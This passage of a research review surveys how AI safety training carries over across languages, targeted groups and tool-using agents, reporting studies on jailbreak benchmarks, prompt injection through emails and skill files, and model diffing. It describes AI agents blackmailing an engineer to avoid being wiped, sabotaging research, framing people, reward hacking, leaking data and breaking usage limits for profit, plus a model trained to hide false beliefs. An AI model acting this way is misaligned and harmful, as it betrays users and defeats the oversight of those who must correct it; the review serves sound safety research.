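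Models that refused up to 69% of the English prompts refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, mainly because they failed to understand the prompts. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, had the highest rate of harmful responses in English, 60%, but showed understanding of only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. If a model has to understand a request to give a harmful answer, and Aya were as likely to give one to a Yoruba prompt it understood as to an English prompt, its rate of harmful responses in Yoruba would be about 0.28 × 0.60, or 17%. That is less than a third of its English rate, but Aya would appear safer in Yoruba only because it understands the language poorly.

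Better language skills could then raise the failure rate, as may have happened with Olmo-3-7B in Amharic. GPT-4o Mini may know enough Yoruba to give harmful responses, and its rate of them was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. All six models are now old, and newer ones probably understand more Yoruba, so testing their refusals in Yoruba is more urgent.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which also tested African languages, describes a case where the model did not refuse a request even though it understood both the language and the intent. A comprehension score is useful because it separates failures like this, which call for more safety training, from failures to understand the request, which call for more training in the language.

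### Harmless training in one language

A company that adapts a model for its own market usually trains it on ordinary examples in the local language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects safety in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight languages and trained six small models on one language at a time. With repeated runs and different settings, the study covered 357 models. The team tested each model on 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language it was trained on. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts.

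The table describes the results for four of the models after one pass through the data.

| Model | Harmful compliance in English | Harmful compliance in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Rose sharply, except after Irish training | Rose sharply, except in Irish |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mostly fell after non-English training | Rose sharply |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose after training in every language | Rose in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish only |
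| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell, except after Chinese training | Fell, except in Chinese |

Gemma-3-4B had the largest gap between the two tests. After training on harmless Portuguese examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training on the same examples in English hardly changed its safety in English. A Brazilian company that adapted this model and repeated only the English test would probably have concluded that it was at least as safe as before.

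Some of these changes may reflect language skills. Before training, the models usually complied less in languages other than English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that training may have improved their ability to answer in those languages. This explanation is less convincing for Portuguese, which is common in training data, than for Irish or Tagalog. General ability, measured in English, did not consistently rise or fall with harmful compliance. Qwen3-0.6B's apparent gain in safety could be a sign of damage, because the model also followed fewer harmless instructions after training.

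The researchers deliberately used strong training settings, although harmful compliance also changed with milder ones. All of the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in large models.

### The group under attack

Safety can also vary within a language, depending on which group a harmful request is about. To measure this, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, built MiJaBench, a benchmark of 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts. Each prompt tries to make a model produce hate speech against one of 16 groups, such as Muslims, women, immigrants or people with disabilities. Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement, a fictional or factual setting, and one of four ways of getting past a refusal, such as role-play or disguising the text in code.

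The researchers ran all the prompts on 14 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of several sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Within a single model, the defence rate (the share of attacks that did not produce harmful content) differed by up to 42% between groups. Each group has about 2,000 prompts per language, so chance explains only a few percentage points of this difference.

The prompts may explain more of the difference between groups. The hateful statements came from existing collections, which contain different statements about different groups. If the statements about one group are more openly hateful, models will recognise them more easily. Brito and colleagues use the same attack strategies for every group and illustrate their finding with an attack in which only the group changes. Changing only the group throughout the benchmark would give a cleaner comparison, although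 some insults make sense only for one group.

They also report that the gap widens as models get larger, and argue that the extra capacity of larger models mainly protects the groups that are already best protected. Part of the widening could come from measuring the gap in percentage points. Suppose one group always has a log-odds advantage of 1.5 over another, in the formula used by Zhang and colleagues. If a small model defends the second group in 2% of attacks, it defends the first in about 8%, a gap of 6 points. If a larger model defends the second group in 35%, it defends the first in about 71%, a gap of 36 points. The larger model is safer for both groups, and its relative preference for one of them has not changed. Comparing the gaps in log-odds as well would show whether larger models discriminate more.

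The researchers also used DPO to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on examples from the benchmark. The model became much better at resisting both attacks on groups and attack strategies that were absent from its training data. A small model can therefore learn refusals that extend beyond the groups in its examples. But it may have learned partly to recognise the style of the prompts, since a single model wrote all of them. Testing it on harmless requests in the same style, about the same groups, would show whether it had begun to refuse the style itself.

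Refusals can also depend on the group the user belongs to. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. In some versions, users said they were Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the instruction contained features of African American English or Singapore English. Saying they were Black increased refusals, while the dialects reduced them to nearly zero.

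Haq and Saldías call this second effect a "dialect jailbreak". The name is somewhat misleading, because the task was not harmful and refusing it was often over-refusal. But they did find that answers to dialect prompts were more negative about sensitive subjects. The dialect appeared only in a short instruction written for the experiment, so the results concern a few conspicuous markers more than ordinary speech. The results suggest that the two models reacted to explicit words about identity and much less to indirect signs of it.

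### Separate rules or a shared mechanism

Brito and colleagues conclude that current training teaches models to protect particular groups rather than giving them a general notion of harm. Another possibility is that models have a general mechanism for refusing, which works only if they recognise an input as harmful. Both would produce uneven failure rates, so the 42% gap is consistent with either. Training a model on only some groups or languages could help distinguish them. If the model learns separate rules, its refusals should not improve for the others, but if it has a shared mechanism, they should improve for any group or language whose harmful requests it recognises.

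The training experiment on MiJaBench fits a shared mechanism better, but it shows only that a small model can learn one from suitable data. Existing models may have learned something narrower. The evidence for languages is more direct. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that these directions are nearly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated along them outside English. Such a model refuses by the same means across languages, and its failures come from not recognising harm.

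Safety training can also transfer to languages that were missing from the data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that transfer works better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. A set of completely separate rules would not produce this pattern, but it would be expected if training spreads more between inputs that a model processes similarly.

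Languages probably share only part of the refusal mechanism. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies a small set of parameters that connects safety behaviour across languages, but these parameters do not account for all of the refusal mechanism in well-resourced languages. In the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, training Gemma-3-4B on languages other than English often made it comply less in English and more in the language of training. A change in a single overall tendency to refuse could not explain both effects, but they could occur if the model's recognition of harm depends partly on the language.

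The evidence is weaker for groups of people, because none of these studies compared the internal refusal mechanism across target groups. A stronger test would use attacks that are identical except for the group they target, and would train a larger model on refusals for half of the groups. The test would also need harmless requests about every group. If the model became better at resisting attacks on the other half and still answered the harmless requests, that would be good evidence that it had learned to recognise hatred in general.

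## From chat to tool use

A chat model acts only by writing to a user. A model with tools, which developers call an agent, can also send emails, delete files and change records, often through many steps that nobody checks. Refusing harmful requests is not enough to make an agent safe, because it can also come across a chance to do harm while working on a harmless task.

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did something wrong to reach their goals. In one fictional scenario, the model reads and answers an organisation's email, and learns from it that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude often chose to blackmail him, and other companies' models sometimes behaved just as badly. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why safety training had not prevented this, using the blackmail scenario and two others in which the model can sabotage research or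 frame someone for a crime. They call these tests honeypots because each one offers the model a tempting way to reach its goal by doing something wrong.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, or training for other abilities might have had harmful side effects. Or safety training might not have covered situations like these, so the model reverted to behaviour from pretraining. They now think this gap in coverage was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat.

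According to this explanation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Many AIs in science fiction behave badly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, which the model plays less fully under another name. It still misbehaved often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

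In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model. It misbehaved significantly less than the comparison model, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. Pretraining-style text can therefore influence this behaviour, but the result does not prove what caused the misbehaviour.

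The evidence against the other two explanations comes from reinforcement learning. Models became better aligned during it, even when they started without any special preparation. This is good evidence that the safety rewards were not encouraging blackmail. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little information about the side effects of training for coding, search or other abilities.

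### Training on near-copies of the test

The most obvious fix was to train on scenarios similar to the honeypots used for testing. Claude wrote tens of thousands of such scenarios, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average misbehaviour rate on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

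They then kept the type of scenario and changed the responses. When generating each response, they added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), then removed it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within society's rules. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but now usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

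These low rates were misleading, because training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. It mostly made the honeypots less useful as a warning. Anthropic used this data to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods.

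### Advice to people facing a dilemma

The most efficient dataset consisted entirely of chats. In each one, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of these chats lowered the honeypot rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model also did better in the automated audit.

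Training on chats without tools improved behaviour with tools, so the absence of tools from Claude 4's safety data cannot fully explain its failures. The quality of the advice about dilemmas in these chats mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 19%, instead of to about 1%.

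The rewriting also complicates the comparison with the test-like data. The team produced those responses with an added instruction and a filter, so some of the 28-fold difference in efficiency may come from better answers rather than the change of subject.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution directly. They had Claude write documents in the style of pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained a base model on them before the usual fine-tuning. Developers call this step midtraining. Training on a large set of these documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they are not comparable with the 22% average on the three honeypots.

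This method needs far more text than the advice chats. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described how an AI reasoned and kept its composure in ordinary but difficult conversations. The researchers do not know whether these psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

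Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the team turned the same documents into questions and answers. Models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less often. Knowledge of the constitution may improve behaviour, but the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, which could have improved both recall and behaviour.

The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. As in the experiment with names, the models had not fully adopted the Claude character.

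### Tools that the model never needs

Another experiment added callable tools and longer, more varied system prompts to the chats used for reinforcement learning. The users' harmful requests stayed the same, and none of the tools helped with them. Mixing these modified chats with plain ones made the honeypot scores improve faster during training.

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial, while the results section calls it "small but significant". The more cautious description is safer to rely on. The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so it does not show which of them helped. Either could make safety prompts look more like an agent's prompts to the model, which would increase the gradient similarity between the two kinds of prompts.

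Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that other companies' models may respond differently. They also acknowledge that they do not fully understand why documents work better than chats, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but the researchers cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions in situations their tests do not cover.

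### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend

The training data may not be the only cause of the gap. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe ways of doing a task are inherently harder to extend to new tasks than unsafe ones. For example, a drone that has learned to fly to one destination might now have to reach another a metre away. If it ignores obstacles, the new route is almost the same as the old one, but if it has to avoid a building, it may have to go around the other side.

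The theory measures this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. If K(Q) is the best way of controlling a system for task Q, the constant is

L = largest possible value of [change in K(Q)] / [change in Q]

If the best controller changes by at most L × d between two tasks a distance d apart, an agent that has learned the best controller for one task can use it on the other with an error of at most L × d. To guarantee an error below 0.1, every new task has to be within 0.1 of a training task if L is 1, and within 0.01 if L is 10. When tasks vary in two dimensions, an L of 10 therefore requires about 100 times as many training tasks as an L of 1.

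Slutzky and colleagues analysed a simple system whose next state is A × (current state) + B × (action) + D × (disturbance). An unsafe controller maximises the expected reward under random disturbances, while a safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbances possible. Under certain conditions, they proved that

L for safe control ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L for unsafe control

R sets the penalty for acting, the double bars measure the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R align. In one dimension with B and R equal to 1, α is also 1, and the factor simplifies to 1/(6A). If A = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If A = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive.

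In this example, the guarantee therefore applies only when less than a sixth of any deviation remains after one step, even if the controller does nothing. Few interesting systems settle that quickly. In simulations, however, the estimated constant for safe control was consistently larger, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. A large constant also does not always make learning hard. For example, a steep straight line has a large constant but can be learned from two points.

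The experiments test generalisation directly. In each, an agent learned to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The table gives the average difference between the agent's outputs and its teacher's. The units vary between settings, so figures are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
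| Simple system, safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simple system, unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding banned areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter, coping with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter, unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated drone to different destinations. In the customer-record experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from GPT-5.2 to create and edit records in a simulated browser. The safe version of GPT-5.2 also took precautions, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The Llama model imitated both versions about equally well on training tasks, but on new tasks its error was 53% higher when it had learned from the safe version.

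The much larger gaps in the simple system and the quadcopter may not carry over to language models. Imitation error also includes harmless departures from the teacher as well as dangerous ones, so it is not a failure rate. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that safety may need a fundamentally different approach, though they acknowledge that they studied only imitation learning.

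### When search training works against refusal

Training a model to use tools can also weaken its existing safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to search Wikipedia or the web while answering questions. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and already refused most harmful requests before this training. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

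An ordinary refusal test would have missed the problem, because the models' refusal scores stayed within a point of their scores before search training. The models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering. But when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, they often sent several harmful queries in a row. The safety score of their queries was up to 69.6% lower than that of the original models.

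Even without the special prompt, the Llama model with web search sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, although its refusal score was above 96 out of 100. Checking only the final answer would miss these queries.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward. A query that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer, so training encourages the model to repeat the question in its search. When the question is harmful, so is the query. This is a side effect of training for another ability, and Kutasov and colleagues reject that kind of explanation for Claude 4's blackmail. Such side effects may not have caused the blackmail, but they do occur in smaller models.

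The models' internal activity may explain why refusals did not protect the searches. The researchers found a direction in that activity that affects how safe the queries are, and search training gradually moved the models towards its harmful end. In Qwen, this direction was nearly at right angles to the one that controls refusal, so a model can move along one while barely moving along the other. Penalising movement towards the harmful end during search training restored the original level of query safety within 200 steps, without reducing accuracy on harmless questions.

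### Harmful instructions hidden in ordinary work

An agent can also receive harmful instructions from a file, email or web page that it reads during a task, which is known as prompt injection. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 cases in realistic workplaces such as a law office and a software company. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to the user's files and email. Each case contained up to 64 turns of conversation, with at least 45 turns of ordinary work before the hidden attack.

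The table gives the share of cases in which the agent fully carried out the harmful action. Skill files are workspace documents that the agent treats as operating procedures.

| Model | All cases | Web pages | Email | Skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
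| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Every model was most vulnerable to the source it had most reason to trust. Vulnerability also depended on the kind of action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the relevant cases but never forwarded passwords or other credentials and never took a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did both in at least 60% of cases.

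The team refined its attacks against leading models, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would fail in everyday use. They also do not measure how much less safe a model is with tools than in chat, because an ordinary chat has no close equivalent of a malicious skill file. A model may be good at refusing harmful requests from its user and still have learned little about which documents to trust. Wei and colleagues cite more direct evidence of a gap from Cartagena and Teixeira, who found that a model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through its tool calls.

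The software around a model may also affect its safety. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time on OpenClaw, 45.8% on a second framework and 48.6% on a third. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If each rate comes from 120 independent cases, the 95% interval for the largest difference runs from about −4 to 21 percentage points.

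### How current agents differ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models than those tests did. One of its tests measures reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

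OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

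Each of these figures is a plain average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first would be much easier to repair but much more dangerous to use for that one kind of task. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, which can help users tell these cases apart.

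The ranking also changes with the behaviour tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company that needs an agent to read email from strangers might therefore choose a different model from one that needs an agent to repair software.

### Learning to respect permissions

Safe behaviour can transfer well between tool tasks when a model learns it from the consequences of its own actions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on tasks where breaking a rule earns a higher reward. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs using a local machine and a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, and the agent can reach the minimum goal without exceeding it, but extra calls still work and let it complete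 more jobs.

One version of the model received a reward only for the work done. Another lost 1 point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. The table compares both with the original model on the same jobs, first with the limit on calls and then with permission to make more.

| | Original model | Rewarded for work only | Penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without breaking the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
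| Share of work done, limited calls | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of work done, more calls allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty works because it is larger than anything the agent can gain by cheating. If the reward equals the share of work done, a run that breaks the limit and does 0.908 of the work earns −0.092 after the penalty of 1, while an honest run that does 0.689 of the work earns 0.689. The penalised model did not become cautious about everything, since it still used more calls in 93.8% of attempts when the instructions allowed them.

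This behaviour carried over to limits with different wording, to a new kind of rule that sets a separate limit for each account, and to tasks where the requirements change partway through. In one such task, the owner revises a validation rule after a report has passed, so the agent needs a new report before it can publish. On 32 tasks with changing requirements, the penalised model finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded only for work.

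The benefit was smaller on some of the harder tasks. When tasks combined changing evidence rules with revoked and renewed permissions, the penalised model's advantage was only 10.9 percentage points. In another set of tasks, where an approval created new obligations, it succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the other model, but it still failed more than a third of the time.

These comparisons also make the penalty look more effective than a comparison with the original model would. Training for work alone made the model less safe, so part of each gain comes from avoiding that damage. On the original computing jobs, the penalised model was 67 points better than the one rewarded only for work, but only 19 points better than the original model. Shen trained and tested the model entirely on tool tasks, so the results do not show whether safety learned in chat would spread as well.

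### What the successful cases have in common

The model in Shen's experiments could read the rule it had to follow. The limits varied, but every task trained the model to obey the stated limit. In the customer-record experiment by Slutzky and colleagues, the teacher had the safety requirements in its prompt, while the student saw only the task, the browser pages and its earlier commands. The student had to work out the rules from examples, and a new task could require a precaution that no example had shown.

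This difference might explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the customer-record experiment with the safety requirements in the student's prompt. If the extra error on new tasks disappeared, the difficulty would lie in inferring unstated rules. If it remained, that would support the view that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend.

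In the honeypots, the model had to recognise for itself that blackmail was wrong, and training on good explanations seems to have partly made up for the lack of a stated rule. An explanation of why sabotage is wrong also applies to blackmail, and to a user's dilemma as much as to the model's own, whereas a transcript of an assistant declining to sabotage a rival shows only one correct choice. This fits the difference between the 15% rate after training on actions alone and the 3% rate with ethical reasoning, although the responses with reasoning may also have been better in other ways.

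Safe behaviour also has to survive later training. The reward for Yang's search agents favoured queries that repeated the question, and nothing in the harmless training data penalised repeating a harmful one. In Shen's experiments, rule-breaking spread even when it increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model rewarded for work alone broke the limit for profit in 97.9% of attempts on the computing jobs. Anthropic's improvements did survive further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness. It is less clear whether they would survive long training on coding or search, and testing this would require scoring the tool calls as well as the final replies.

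## Measuring where fine-tuning changed the model

Most of the experiments described so far tested a few regions that researchers already suspected were weak. To map effect coverage more widely, a developer has to compare the model before and after safety fine-tuning in every region and work out how much change each region needed.

### Mapping effect coverage

The developer first chooses the regions, for example 20 languages, each with and without tools. They then prepare the same 200 harmful requests for every region, translated or built into a tool task, along with harmless requests to detect over-refusal. If each region had its own requests, a region could look weak only because its requests were harder to refuse. Both versions of the model then answer every prompt with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and the same grader scores all the answers.

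Let b be a region's failure rate before safety fine-tuning, a the rate afterwards, and t the highest rate the developer will accept. Then

change needed = b − t, or zero if b is already below t

change made = b − a

The table shows four invented regions with t = 2%. For the KL divergence, each answer counts as either harmful or harmless. Changes are in percentage points.

| Region | Before | After | Change needed | Change made | KL divergence |
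|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 60% | 2% | 58 | 58 | 0.81 |
| Danish chat | 1% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Tool use | 60% | 59% | 58 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| A rarely written language | 6% | 20% | 4 | −14 | 0.11 |

Divergence is the same, near zero, for Danish chat and for tool use. Training changed little in Danish chat because the model was already safe there, but the model still fails on 59% of tool-use requests. Failure rates are therefore needed alongside divergence to identify which of the two regions is dangerous. The rarely written language has the second-highest divergence because the model became worse there, as Olmo-3-7B did in Amharic.

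Dividing the change made by the change needed gives 100% for English chat and less than 2% for tool use. This ratio is undefined for Danish and erratic wherever little change was needed, so it is better to report the change made and the change needed separately.

Small changes are also hard to measure. If the two versions answered separate sets of 200 tool-use prompts, the 95% interval for the change would be about ±10 points. If both versions answered the same 200 prompts, and 5% of the answers changed from harmful to harmless while 4% changed the other way, the interval would be only about ±4 points.

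Researchers have made similar maps for later fine-tuning that adapts a model to a task. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports safety changes in 11 hazard categories. Gemma became less safe in all 11, while Llama was the most stable of the four model families. These figures are changes from each starting model, so they don't show how much change was needed.

A map of where fine-tuning changed a model describes one version of that model as scored by one grader, and it does not transfer well to other models. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in many categories, fine-tuned versions of the same model differed from one another by more than the average shift. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. The scores from their two graders,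 one for harmful content and one for compliance, also did not agree.

### Separating safety training from other post-training

Using the base model as the baseline does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the base and finished models differ in much more than safety. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions can give more useful answers to harmful requests, and the comparison combines this effect with that of safety training.

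A version trained only for helpfulness separates the two. The developer starts from the same base model and repeats post-training with the same data and settings, but leaves out the safety examples and safety rewards. The total change then splits into two parts:

final − base = (helpful-only − base) + (final − helpful-only)

Suppose the failure rates are as follows.

| Region | Base | Helpful-only | Final |
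|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 85% | 3% |
| Swahili | 5% | 40% | 20% |

In Swahili, instruction training made the model 35 points worse, from 5% to 40%, and safety training then recovered 20 points. Comparing the final model only with the base model would show a 15-point worsening and wrongly suggest that safety training caused it. Reaching the 2% target from 40% required a 38-point reduction, and safety training achieved about half of that. Measured from the base model's 5%, the required reduction would have appeared to be only 3 points.

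Comparing a model with its helpful-only version does not perfectly isolate the effect of safety training. Ordinary training examples may contain refusals, especially if another safety-trained model wrote the examples, so the developer has to filter out those refusals too. Safety examples can also affect how well the model learns other skills, and a second training run differs from the first partly by chance. Training several versions with different seeds would show how much chance matters, but is expensive for a large model. Outsiders rarely have a helpful-only version of a commercial model, but they could train one for Olmo 3 because its developers published the data.

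### Output divergence

Several tools compare two models without a list of behaviours to test. They can all show what training changed, but a gap in coverage is a place where training changed too little. Identifying a gap therefore also requires measuring the failure rate.

The simplest tool is KL divergence, which needs only two models and a set of texts. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured typical values on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a collection of pretraining text. It estimated the divergence from the probability each model gave to each passage, and expressed it in bits per byte of text.

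| Models compared | Typical divergence |
|---|---|
| Same small model pretrained with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding parameters to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

Developers round a model's parameters to save memory, usually without much effect on what users see. Yet rounding changed the predictions about as much as fine-tuning did. The comparison is rough because the two rows use different sets of models. Still, it shows that the size of a divergence is weak evidence of whether anything important changed.

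Kishino and colleagues did not examine how their values would differ on other kinds of text. A single value for general text is also an average, so it can hide a large change in one region.

Measuring each region separately avoids this problem. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) did this for four tasks after training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on only one of them, a number puzzle called Countdown. The table gives the divergence from the starting model for two training methods: GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and keep what works.

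| Task tested | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (trained) | 0.376 | 0.206 |
| Mathematics | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Science | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 0.049 | 0.133 |

The average divergence on the three untrained tasks was about an eighth of the divergence on Countdown after GRPO, and about half after evolution strategies. The training method can therefore affect how far a change spreads, even when the training task is the same. The GRPO value for science varied a lot between seeds, and divergence does not measure whether the answers got better.

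A related tool, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. It subtracts the starting model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts, and counts which tokens most often appear among the 100 largest increases. Kocher, West and colleagues tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

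The choice of text affected the results. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared in the list only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. A developer could therefore run the tool separately on each region. But an auditor who saw only a token would still have to work out the belief behind it. "Kotlin", for example, was high on the list because of a belief about one feature of that programming language.

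### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can also read both models' answers and describe the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and have a language model list the differences between each pair. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in one sentence. They then attribute each behaviour to whichever model showed it more often.

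A judge then checks each sentence on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often the sentence is right about which model shows it on those prompts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the sentence saying it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. The method also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

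The summary method missed the planted change in a second model, which researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. Even on those, it appeared in less than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them. The model did show the assumption on questions chosen to elicit it, such as what to wear to a wedding. The method can't detect a change that its prompts don't trigger, and a general sample may contain few or no prompts from a rare region.

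Mixing regions can also hide a change. Kempf and colleagues discard a group of differences if fewer than 65% of them point to the same model. If safety training made a model refuse more in English and less in Swahili, and the prompts were evenly divided between the two languages, the differences about refusing could fall below that threshold and be left out of the report. Running the method on one region at a time would prevent this.

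The same team tested whether KL divergence could find interesting differences automatically. They compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and scored each token position as

score = KL divergence / (entropy of model 1 + entropy of model 2)

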